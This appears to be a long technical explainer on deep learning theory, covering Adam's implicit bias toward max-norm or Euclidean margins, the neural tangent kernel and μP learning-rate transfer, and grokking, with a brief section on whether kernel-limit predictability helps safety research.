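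Ignoring gradient noise is therefore a better approximation for language-model pretraining than it was for older image classifiers. The large batches in the experiment held about 1 million tokens, while *K2-Horizon* used batches of 34 million, which should reduce the noise further. But the models were small, and the result concerns only noise, so it doesn't show that the learning rate can be ignored. The team also found that weight decay still helped in single-pass training. Fine-tuning that repeats a small dataset is closer to the case of those image classifiers, where noise can change the solution.

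### How Adam changes from sign descent to gradient descent

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are between 0 and 1 and determine how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages. Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and its default in PyTorch is 10⁻⁸.

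If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so each weight moves by about ηg/(|g| + ε). When |g| is much larger than ε, this is about η times the sign of g. Two weights with gradients of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ then move by almost the same amount. When |g| is much smaller than ε, the step is about ηg/ε, which is gradient descent with a learning rate 10⁸ times higher if ε is 10⁻⁸. With gradients of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹², the first weight moves about 100 times as far as the second.

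These two kinds of step lead to different classifiers. Sign descent lowers the loss as much as possible for a given change in the largest-moving weight. On separable data, it leads to the largest margin after scaling by the largest absolute weight (the max-norm margin), while plain gradient descent leads to the largest margin after scaling by the l2 norm of the weights (the Euclidean margin). For a single training example with inputs (2, 1) and label +1, sign descent from zero moves the weights along (1, 1), and gradient descent moves them along (2, 1). Both classify the example correctly, but sign descent labels the new input (1, −1.5) as −1 and gradient descent labels it as +1.

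Earlier theorems about Adam have opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about ε. If ε is zero, full-batch Adam approaches the largest max-norm margin on separable data under suitable learning-rate schedules. If ε is positive and training continues forever, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, and Adam approaches the largest Euclidean margin.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out what happens in between. They studied linear classifiers trained with full-batch Adam, with a learning rate of η₀(t + 1)^(−a) at step t. For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after

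Θ(log(1/ε)^(1/(1−a)))

steps. While Adam behaves like sign descent, the smallest m (output times label) over the training examples grows roughly in proportion to the sum of the learning rates so far, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with it. The gradient therefore reaches the size of ε when this sum is about log(1/ε)/γ, where γ is the largest possible max-norm margin. The sum grows like t^(1−a), which gives the exponent in the formula.

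At that point, the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. To change its direction, the weights must move by an amount comparable to their current size, which is of order log(1/ε). But they now move as in plain gradient descent, where the distance grows only like the logarithm of the summed learning rates. If the max-norm and Euclidean solutions differ, reaching a fixed Euclidean margin that no max-norm solution has takes

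ε^(−Θ(1)/(1−a))

steps. For a = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε) is 18.4, so the first formula gives about 340 steps and the second gives 10¹⁶ raised to an unknown positive constant. If that constant were 1/2, the second number would be 10⁸.

The figure of 340 also omits constants, which can be very large. At a = 1/2, the leading term is (18.4/(2η₀γ))². With η₀ = 0.001 and γ = 50, this is about 34,000 steps, and with γ = 1 it is about 85 million. The formulas are more useful for showing how far apart the two changes are than for predicting when either happens. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, the gap is wider, because the change in the updates takes polynomially many steps in 1/ε and the change in the classifier takes exponentially many.

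Fan and Szepesvári's experiments support the separation. On eight artificial datasets with a = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻¹¹, Adam's updates came within about 6% of the scaled gradient while 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained.

They also trained a two-layer network on 100 handwritten digits with a constant learning rate and the default ε. It classified all the training digits correctly within about five steps, and its updates were gradient-like by about step 2,970. After 100,000 steps, 70% of the gap between the margins reached by sign descent and gradient descent remained. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ made the updates gradient-like by about step 1,100, but only three of the eight runs closed half the gap and kept it closed.

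### Batches and learning-rate schedules

The max-norm result for ε = 0 also depends on computing each gradient from the full dataset. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained on one example at a time. In that case, v averages the squared gradients of individual examples, which is different from the square of their average. When β₂ is close to 1, the movement of a weight over one pass through the data is roughly proportional to

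Σgᵢ / √(Σgᵢ²)

where gᵢ is the gradient from example i. Suppose two examples give one weight gradients of 3 and −2, and give another weight gradients of 1 and 1. The formula gives 0.28 for the first weight and 1.41 for the second. Full-batch Adam would move both by the same amount, because both total gradients are positive.

The resulting bias depends on the data. If all the features of each example have the same absolute value, Adam divides every weight's update by the same number, so the scaling doesn't change the update's direction. Baek and colleagues proved that single-example Adam then converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin, given a suitable decaying learning rate and a loss that goes to zero. For other datasets, they analyzed a simplified version of the algorithm and found that the norm used to measure the margin depends on the data. Sign descent with momentum,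 by contrast, keeps the max-norm bias at any batch size if its momentum constant is close enough to 1.

This only appears to conflict with the finding that batch noise hardly matters in single-pass training. Baek and colleagues studied repeated passes over a fixed, separable dataset, with a loss approaching zero, and language-model pretraining has neither property.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) showed that in deeper networks the learning-rate schedule matters too. They analysed a continuous-time version of full-batch Adam with ε = 0, in networks of depth D without bias terms, and assumed that the loss goes to zero. The learning rate again falls like t^(−a). If a is greater than 1 − 1/D, Adam has the max-norm bias. If a is between 1/2 − 1/D and 1 − 1/D, they proved the same bias only by also assuming that the gradient settles into a fixed direction with no zero components.

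Gronich and Vardi proved that, for deep linear networks, no norm describes the solutions of all runs if a is less than 1/2 − 1/D, which includes a constant learning rate at any depth above 2. This is because v can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step. The gradients eventually fall faster than √v can, so large gradients from early in the run continue to dominate it. The ratios between different weights' values of v then freeze, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed scaling for each weight. It favours a weighted Euclidean margin, but the weighting depends on the run's history, including its starting point.

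In tests with three-layer networks on handwritten digits, the schedule with a = 0.7 produced the largest max-norm margin and the schedules with a = 0.1 and a = 0 produced the smallest. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the margins were similar for most of training. Late in the runs, the Euclidean margin rose, and the max-norm margin fell under the faster-decaying schedules, but the order of the schedules did not change. This agrees with Fan and Szepesvári's finding that a classifier retains the effects of its early updates for a long time.

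### Which bias applies to which run

| Training run | Bias supported by the theory | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, full batch, decaying learning rate, around the time the updates become gradient-like | Close to the largest max-norm margin | Fan and Szepesvári |
| The same run continued for far longer | Largest Euclidean margin | Fan and Szepesvári |
| Linear classifier, one example per step, negligible ε | Depends on the data, and is Euclidean in special cases | Baek and colleagues |
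| Deep network, full batch, fast-decaying learning rate, negligible ε | Max-norm margin | Gronich and Vardi |
| Network deeper than two layers, full batch, constant learning rate, negligible ε | Weighted Euclidean margin that depends on the run's history | Gronich and Vardi |

None of these results covers language-model pretraining directly, but very small gradients can occur there too. If a gradient of length 0.1 were spread evenly over the 375 billion weights of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, each weight's gradient would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, only 16 times the default ε. Some weights could then receive updates closer to gradient descent than to sign descent, even at a high loss.

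The choice of optimizer can affect how researchers interpret a linear probe. The max-norm solution depends on the coordinate axes used to describe a network's activations, while the Euclidean solution doesn't. In the example with inputs (2, 1), sign descent finds the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the inputs lie along one of them, it finds the direction of the inputs. A probe trained with Adam may therefore partly reflect the choice of axes. Researchers who want the Euclidean solution would do better to use plain gradient descent, or to train to convergence with an l2 penalty, than to run Adam for longer.

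## When does a wide network behave like an infinitely wide one?

Developers choose a network's width before training starts, and large models are thousands of neurons wide. In the kernel regime, theorists can write down the whole training curve, including its endpoint. The rich regime is harder to solve, but the learning-rate rule mentioned earlier comes from it.

### From a network to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for the input x. Close to the starting weights θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

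f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is the linearized network. It is linear in the weights, with ∇f(x; θ₀) as a fixed list of features, but it can still be a complicated function of x.

Suppose the training examples xᵢ have targets yᵢ and the loss is L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Under gradient flow, the output for any input x changes at the rate

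df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much a step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x. The equation holds for every network, but K normally depends on the weights, so it changes during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that in the infinite-width limit K is the same for every random draw of the initial weights and stays constant during training.

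A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows why:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x)

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and all the a's and w's start as random numbers of size about 1. The factor 1/√n, known as NTK scaling, keeps the output's size at about 1, because n terms with random signs add up to about √n. It also makes the gradient of the output with respect to each weight about 1/√n. If every weight moves by 1/√n in the direction that improves the output, each changes the output by about 1/n, and together they change it by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight needs to move only about 0.01.

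K is an average over neurons, so it changes by about 1% at most. The neurons' changes also have random signs and largely cancel, so K changes only by order 1/n, or about 0.01%. In deeper networks, all the layers contribute. Jacot and colleagues point out that each hidden neuron changes less as the width grows, but the combined effect on the output does not shrink.

### Fast and slow directions

With K fixed, the equation has an exact solution. Let r(t) be the list of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the training examples, and let K also stand for the matrix of kernel values between them. Then

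r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0)

and the output for a new input x is

f(x; t) = f(x; 0) − k(x) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) r(0)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training examples, and I is the identity matrix. The errors shrink along each eigenvector of K at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

If K is 5.05 between each of two similar inputs and itself, and 4.95 between the two, the eigenvalue is 10 for the average of their errors and 0.1 for the difference. If the outputs start at zero and the targets are 3 and 1, the outputs at t = 0.5 are 2.04 and 1.94. The network has learned the average almost perfectly but only about 5% of the difference. The outputs don't reach 2.99 and 1.01 until t = 50. In ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the average is correct after one step, while the difference takes about 500 steps. A higher learning rate cannot help much, because training diverges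 above 2/10 = 0.2.

Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason for early stopping. If the two targets differ only because of noise, the network predicts better at t = 0.5 than at t = 50. If the difference is real, stopping early prevents the network from learning it.

### How closely finite networks follow their kernels

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that a network of width n and its linearization stay within a distance of order 1/√n of each other, however long training lasts. The proof assumes squared loss, a fixed dataset, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalues.

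One experiment measured how much the kernel K changes in practice, using networks of many widths n with three hidden layers, each trained on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in K fell roughly as 1/n. The random difference between a finite network's initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel falls more slowly, as 1/√n. Using a network's own initial kernel therefore gave better predictions of its training than using the infinite-width formula.

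Lee and colleagues then compared whole training runs with the predictions. A network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 learned to tell horses from planes in 256 photographs, and its outputs, losses and even individual weights stayed close to the predicted curves. A convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer also stayed close to its linearization when both were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The match got worse with larger datasets and better with larger networks. With the −log p loss, the match could get much worse late in training, when the outputs keep growing. This fits the earlier result that a classifier eventually leaves the kernel regime.

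These experiments used learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow, and most used networks that were very wide for their datasets. Ordinary networks often behave differently. With squared loss and a fixed kernel, the sharpness would stay constant, so the steep rise that Cohen and colleagues measured in ordinary networks suggests that the networks' kernels were changing. Kernels also tend to perform worse than networks. In 2019, the exact NTK of a deep convolutional network classified 77% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 6 percentage points less than the network itself.

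### The ratio of depth to width

A deeper network must be wider to behave like an infinitely wide one. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin show in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that, under NTK scaling, the ratio of depth to width controls how far a network departs from the infinite-width description. Each layer adds a deviation of order 1/width, and these accumulate, so 50 layers of width 1,000 deviate about as much as 5 layers of width 100. The network stops learning features if width alone goes to infinity, but keeps learning them at any size if depth grows in proportion to width.

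Theorists can calculate deviations from the infinite-width limit term by term. According to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), the rate at which K changes depends on a third-order kernel, whose own rate of change depends on a fourth-order one, and so on. In wide networks the later terms are small enough to leave out. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, computed the first correction to the kernel's statistics and found it matched simulated networks from a width of about 20. This result supports the expansion for the kernel's statistics but doesn't test it over a long training run.

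In comments on a summary of their book by LessWrong user jylin04, Roberts and Yaida put the ratio of depth to width for many successful networks, including GPT-3, at around 0.01 and at most 0.1. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives 0.008. After the first correction, the remaining error is of the order of the ratio squared, or about 1% for a ratio of 0.1. But Simon and colleagues list this ratio as relevant for networks without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Transformers such as GPT-3 have these connections, so a small ratio is weaker evidence about how they behave.

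### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the practical setting most likely to stay near the kernel regime, because it starts from weights that already work and usually moves them only a little. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* using RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and added a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its linearization. The two tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether they express a positive opinion (SST-2).

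| Task | Penalty strength | Distance moved | Divergence from linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. A moderate penalty brought the models closer together with almost no loss of accuracy. But 0.54 is a large divergence for a task with two possible answers. The divergence would be that large if one model were certain of an answer and the other gave it a probability of 58%. Even with a penalty of 10, the divergence for SST-2 is equivalent to the second model giving that answer a probability of 65%. So the linearized model is a rough guide to what fine-tuning does here, but a poor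 substitute for the fine-tuned model.

The kernel can still be useful for rough predictions. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it from 32 examples per dataset and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both. In the two-input example, this ratio is about 100. When they trained the same layers on four datasets, accuracy tended to be lower on datasets with a higher ratio. The ratio was less reliable for choosing which layers to train. For the largest dataset, computing the kernel took about 4 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning.

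Larger models may behave similarly. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports an experimental check that supports lazy training in LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 64 times the size of RoBERTa. But Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that earlier work on fine-tuning with prompts found kernel behavior on only some tasks. Anyone who relies on the kernel approximation, for instance to compute a robustness certificate from the NTK, would need to check that it holds for their model and task.

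### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

If the factor in front of the one-layer network is 1/n instead of 1/√n, the gradient for each weight falls to about 1/n. To change the output by 1, every weight then has to move by about 1, whatever the width. With 10,000 neurons, that is 100 times as far as under NTK scaling. K therefore changes, and the network is in the rich regime. The learning rate has to grow in proportion to n, or the weights will barely move.

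This is the mean-field limit. The maximal update parametrization (μP) extends it to deep networks. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the features in every layer change as much as possible without diverging as the width grows.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, compared NTK and μP scaling on CIFAR-10. They started from a 64-channel convolutional network, set up so that it trained identically under both, and then made it wider. Wider networks had a higher loss on new images under NTK scaling and a lower loss under μP.

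In tests of μP on millions of images and on text from Wikipedia, the loss curves of networks of different widths began to coincide at widths used in practice, and so did their outputs for individual test examples and their learned features. The infinite-width limit therefore describes networks of this kind well at realistic sizes. The remaining gap was mostly systematic. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks, which removes the effect of random initial weights, helped less than making one network wider.

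### Learning rates that transfer across widths

A developer can try many learning rates on a small model, but doing the same on a large one takes too much compute. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate changes with width. With μP, features should change at a similar rate in narrow and wide networks, so the best learning rate for a small model should also suit a large one.

Under Adam, each weight moves by about η per step, and a hidden neuron with n inputs sums the effects of n such changes. If the changes line up with the inputs, the total effect is proportional to ηn. μP therefore divides the hidden layers' learning rate by m when the width grows by a factor of m. If a rate of 0.004 works best at width 128, μP uses 0.00025 at width 2,048.

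*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that learning rates transfer across widths, for linear networks. As width grows, the best base learning rate in these networks approaches a nonzero constant under μP, but not under standard or NTK scaling. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), there is still no proof for general networks, and small width-dependent terms can build up over long training.

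In experiments, hyperparameters usually transfer well across width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that μP consistently beat standard scaling, although the optimizers Shampoo and SOAP needed additional fixes. Transfer across depth is less settled, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes disagreement in the literature.

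The most serious challenge concerns long runs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. They tracked how much each step changes the weights relative to their size. Late in training, this relative change is proportional to the square root of the learning rate times the weight decay. If the network is 16 times as wide, μP divides the learning rate by 16, so the relative change falls to a quarter. The learning rate transferred poorly under this scaling, even though the theory recommends it. It transferred well when they also multiplied the weight decay by 16, which restores the relative change to its original size.

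The theory fails here because of another order of limits. μP assumes that a step changes a token's features mainly through that token's own contribution to the gradient, which is true if the width is much larger than the batch. In these experiments, the batches held about a million tokens and the widest network had a width of 2,048. If the tokens' gradients were unrelated, the combined effect of the other tokens would be about 23 times as large as the token's own (√(1,048,576/2,048)). μP's assumption holds only briefly, early in training, when the gradients resemble each other.

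Kosson and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of μP in long runs is to keep the first steps small, as learning rate warmup does. Some specially shaped warmup schedules worked nearly as well as μP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise describes recent research in which μP helps mainly early in training and longer runs need adjusted weight decay.

μP is still the best example of useful advice from a training limit. Several open language models have used versions of it, even though its original justification covers only a small part of a run. Engineers could find and correct the problem because a recommendation can be tested directly.

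### Does predictability near the kernel limit help safety?

Commenters on jylin04's summary disagreed about which limit safety researchers should study. Roberts argued that NTK scaling is close to common practice and that its equations can be solved, including for the end of training. Under μP, the corrections are too strong for the same methods to work. He suggested that safety researchers might therefore be making things harder for themselves by choosing μP. He and Yaida added that their theory is at least a solvable model of how networks learn features, which could reveal general principles for interpretability.

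A safety researcher objected that the theory is most accurate for networks that learn the fewest features, and that feature learning is what safety researchers worry about. On this view, a network becomes more predictable only to the extent that it becomes less capable. Roberts and Yaida agreed that a lower ratio of depth to width reduces feature learning, but replied that practical networks seem to work well at low ratios, where the first correction already includes some feature learning. A higher ratio also makes training vary more between random starts, so an intermediate ratio should be optimal.

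The reply would be convincing if the first correction captured the features that matter for dangerous capabilities, but nobody has shown that it does for large language models. The results of Atanasov and colleagues suggest that it may not, since the networks that improved with width were those whose features kept changing. Simon and colleagues note that linearized networks often need many more examples than real ones. A forecast based on the kernel could therefore underestimate how quickly a model will acquire a new ability.

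Roberts's argument about common practice has also weakened as more developers have adopted μP. But using μP does not by itself make a model safer or easier to understand. The blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls μP the main application of deep learning theory and says it is not relevant to safety by itself, except as a reason not to use the NTK as a model of real networks. For safety work, the kernel limit is most useful where researchers can measure how far a network has moved from its linearization, as they can in fine-tuning.

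## What does delayed generalization show about when training should stop?

Early stopping helps a classifier trained on noisy labels, but in grokking it would end training before the network learns the general rule. The network still performs at about chance level on new data long after it has fit its training data, and its training loss barely changes when it later learns the rule.

### The original experiment

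In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations. One table was for division modulo 97, where a/b is the number c for which b × c and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. The network had about 400,000 parameters and trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input gave no information about the number's size.

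The network got almost all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again. A developer who stopped the run because this loss was rising would have ended it long before the network learned division.

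The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a task with permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on about 25% to 30% of the table and found that removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on new equations followed training accuracy more closely. A long plateau also doesn't indicate that generalization will follow. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorized their training equations, even when trained on 95% of the table.

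### What changes during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers and computing each gradient on the full training set. The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. Its output for a candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of

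cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and a neighbouring number scores about −2. When the team removed any of these five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose significantly. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

Because the team knew the algorithm, they could measure how much the network relied on it earlier in training. By epoch 1,400, the network had memorized the training data. From then until epoch 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training data. The network was replacing its memorized answers with the general algorithm. The test loss then fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorized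 solution.

So the network made steady progress during the plateau that the ordinary loss curves did not show. But someone monitoring training could have seen this progress only by knowing what to look for. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the test loss would drop.

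### From a kernel solution to a low-norm solution

The two-weight model shows how a model can improve after it has fitted its data. With weight decay of strength κ, each gradient step also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηκ. Starting from (2, −2) with η = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the model fits its training example within about ten steps, with weights near (3, −1). After that, the sum of the weights stays close to 2, but their difference shrinks by 0.1% per step. If the true rule is x₁ + x₂, the correct prediction for the new input (1, 0) is 1. The model predicts almost 3 after ten steps, 1.7 after 1,100 and 1.02 after 4,600, with a training error near zero throughout.

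In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar account for neural networks. A network that starts in the kernel regime first fits the data with its initial features and learns better ones only later. They argue that a long delay requires an initial kernel that suits the task poorly and enough data to determine the rule, but not so much that the test loss follows the training loss from the start.

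Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that this can happen. Their theorem covers smooth networks of the kind that Lyu and Li studied, whose output scales with the D-th power of the weights. The initial scale α is large, the weight decay is small, the initial output is zero and training follows gradient flow. In the early phase, the weights shrink but hardly change direction:

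θ(t) ≈ e^(−κt) θ(0)

A small change in the direction of the weights changes the output in proportion to (αe^(−κt))^D. While this factor is large, the network can fit the data by changing direction very slightly, and it acts as a kernel classifier. With α = 100 and D = 2, the factor starts at 10,000. It falls to 1 at time

t = (1/κ) log α

and from then on the network has to change direction substantially to keep fitting the data. Lyu and colleagues proved that, as α goes to infinity, the network is still at the kernel's maximum-margin classifier at 99% of this time. By 101%, it has reached a stationary point of its own margin-maximization problem. The change therefore takes up only a small share of the total wait, which explains why it looks sudden.

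Weight decay makes the rich regime much easier to reach. Without it, Moroshko and colleagues' network with α = 100 stays in the kernel regime at any loss an ordinary run reaches. Weight decay lets the network leave that regime by shrinking its weights, which takes a training time of about 4.6/κ.

Experiments support the roles of both α and κ. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network to add modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 10⁻⁴. The network fitted the training data within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

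*Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, attributes grokking to poor initialization. Smaller initial weights can put a network in the rich regime from the start and remove the delay. A developer who suspects that poor initialization is causing a plateau may therefore do better to restart with smaller weights than to keep training.

### How long the delay lasts

Weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of r in about

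ln r / (ηκ)

steps. For a factor of 3, a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a decay of 0.1, this is 1.1/0.0001, or about 11,000 steps. With a decay of 0.01, it is about 110,000.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed that this timescale determines the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Their law is

delay = Θ( log(V₁/V₂) / (ηκ) )

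where V₁ is the sum of the squared weights when the network has fitted its data, and V₂ is the same sum after it has generalized. They tested the law on 293 runs, most of them one-layer transformers learning modular addition. The table compares the approximate delays in one set of runs, at a learning rate of 10⁻³, with the time that weight decay alone would need to reduce V₁ to V₂.

| Weight decay κ | V₁ | V₂ | Steps needed by weight decay alone | Measured delay in steps |
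|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The simple estimate is within about 20% in every row, but it uses V₂, which nobody knows until the network has generalized. A forecast Truong and colleagues made at the moment of fitting had an average error of 35%.

At a weight decay of 0.01 or less, none of the networks generalized within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that such weak decay creates no gap between the norms. But shrinking the weights by a factor of 3 would take at least 110,000 steps at these settings, so the runs were too short to test that conclusion. Strong decay causes a different failure. Only three of ten networks generalized at a decay of 2, and none did at 5.

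The law is less accurate for the learning rate. It predicts that a rate 20 times lower makes the delay about 20 times longer if the norms stay the same. In the experiments, lowering the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 raised the average time to generalization from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of about 120.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived an exact result for linear models trained with squared loss and momentum. Some directions in weight space have no effect on the training predictions but do affect predictions on new data. In the two-weight model, the difference between the weights is such a direction. If d is the initial distance from the final solution along these directions, and training has to reduce it to τ, the delay is about

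((1 − β)/(ηκ)) log(d/τ)

where β is the momentum constant. The factor 1 − β appears when weight decay enters as a penalty in the loss. If the optimizer shrinks the weights directly, the factor disappears, and at β = 0.9 the delay is ten times as long.

Kim tested the formula on a small nonlinear network that learned addition modulo 17, with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηκ). All of these runs used the same initial weights and training data, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the delay would vary with different ones. The theory also doesn't explain why test accuracy jumps, or why some networks grok without weight decay.

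### Grokking without weight decay or a falling norm

Power and colleagues' million-step run used Adam with no weight decay. Lyu and colleagues' network also reached perfect test accuracy without weight decay, but gradually. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, never generalized without weight decay or some other regularization.

Numerical precision may explain some of these differences. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks without regularization often stop learning because of rounding errors. After fitting the data, such a network keeps scaling up its outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. With two possible answers, the computed probability of the correct one therefore becomes exactly 1 once its output leads by about 17. The computed loss and gradient for that example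 are then zero, so it no longer contributes to learning. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns outputs into probabilities with a more stable one, networks grokked without regularization. A failure to generalize can therefore come from the number format rather than the training algorithm.

Other regularizers can replace weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, produced grokking with a small l1 penalty and with a penalty that favours low-rank weight matrices. They proved that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) if the penalty favours a solution that generalizes. In their l1 runs on modular addition, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose while the network generalized, so a falling norm is not a reliable sign of grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under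 Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal role of the norm as unclear.

The delay can also come from the data. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model whose inputs have many noise features and one feature of small size s that always reveals the label. The model quickly fits most of the training labels with the noise features, but it learns the useful feature on a timescale of about 1/s, even without weight decay.

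Weight decay can prevent generalization in this model. The useful feature's final contribution is 1 − κ/(sq), or zero if this is negative, where κ is the weight decay and q is the share of the labels' variance that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. If s is 0.01, a decay of 0.001 is enough to remove the useful feature.

In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found an even longer delay in a linear classifier without weight decay. The classifier adds a constant, called the bias, to its output. If one class has more support vectors than the other, the bias settles at a nonzero value b, although the best boundary has a bias of zero. The boundary's distance from its correct position is |b| divided by the length of the weight vector, and that length grows only like log t, where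 t is the training time. The time needed to reach a given accuracy near the boundary therefore grows exponentially with |b|.

In experiments by Vedantam and colleagues, accuracy on test points close to the boundary first rose, then fell to 50%, and recovered only after about a million epochs. On ordinary test points, a comparable classifier was almost perfect after about 100 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues say that this is not grokking in its usual form. But an ordinary test would miss this large and long-lasting failure on rare inputs.

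### Does grokking occur in language models?

The toy experiments suggest that pretraining should rarely produce a long delay. Power et al. and Nanda et al. both found that the gap between training and test performance closes with enough data. If a model sees most of its text only once, it can't fit a fixed training set long before it generalizes. A delay could still occur for particular skills or for data the model sees many times.

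Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such delays in checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Scores on benchmarks for mathematics, code and knowledge kept improving after the loss on related training samples had levelled off, and the timing differed between kinds of data. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The routes that different samples took through these experts became more similar during this period, which suggests that the model was still reorganizing how it processed text.

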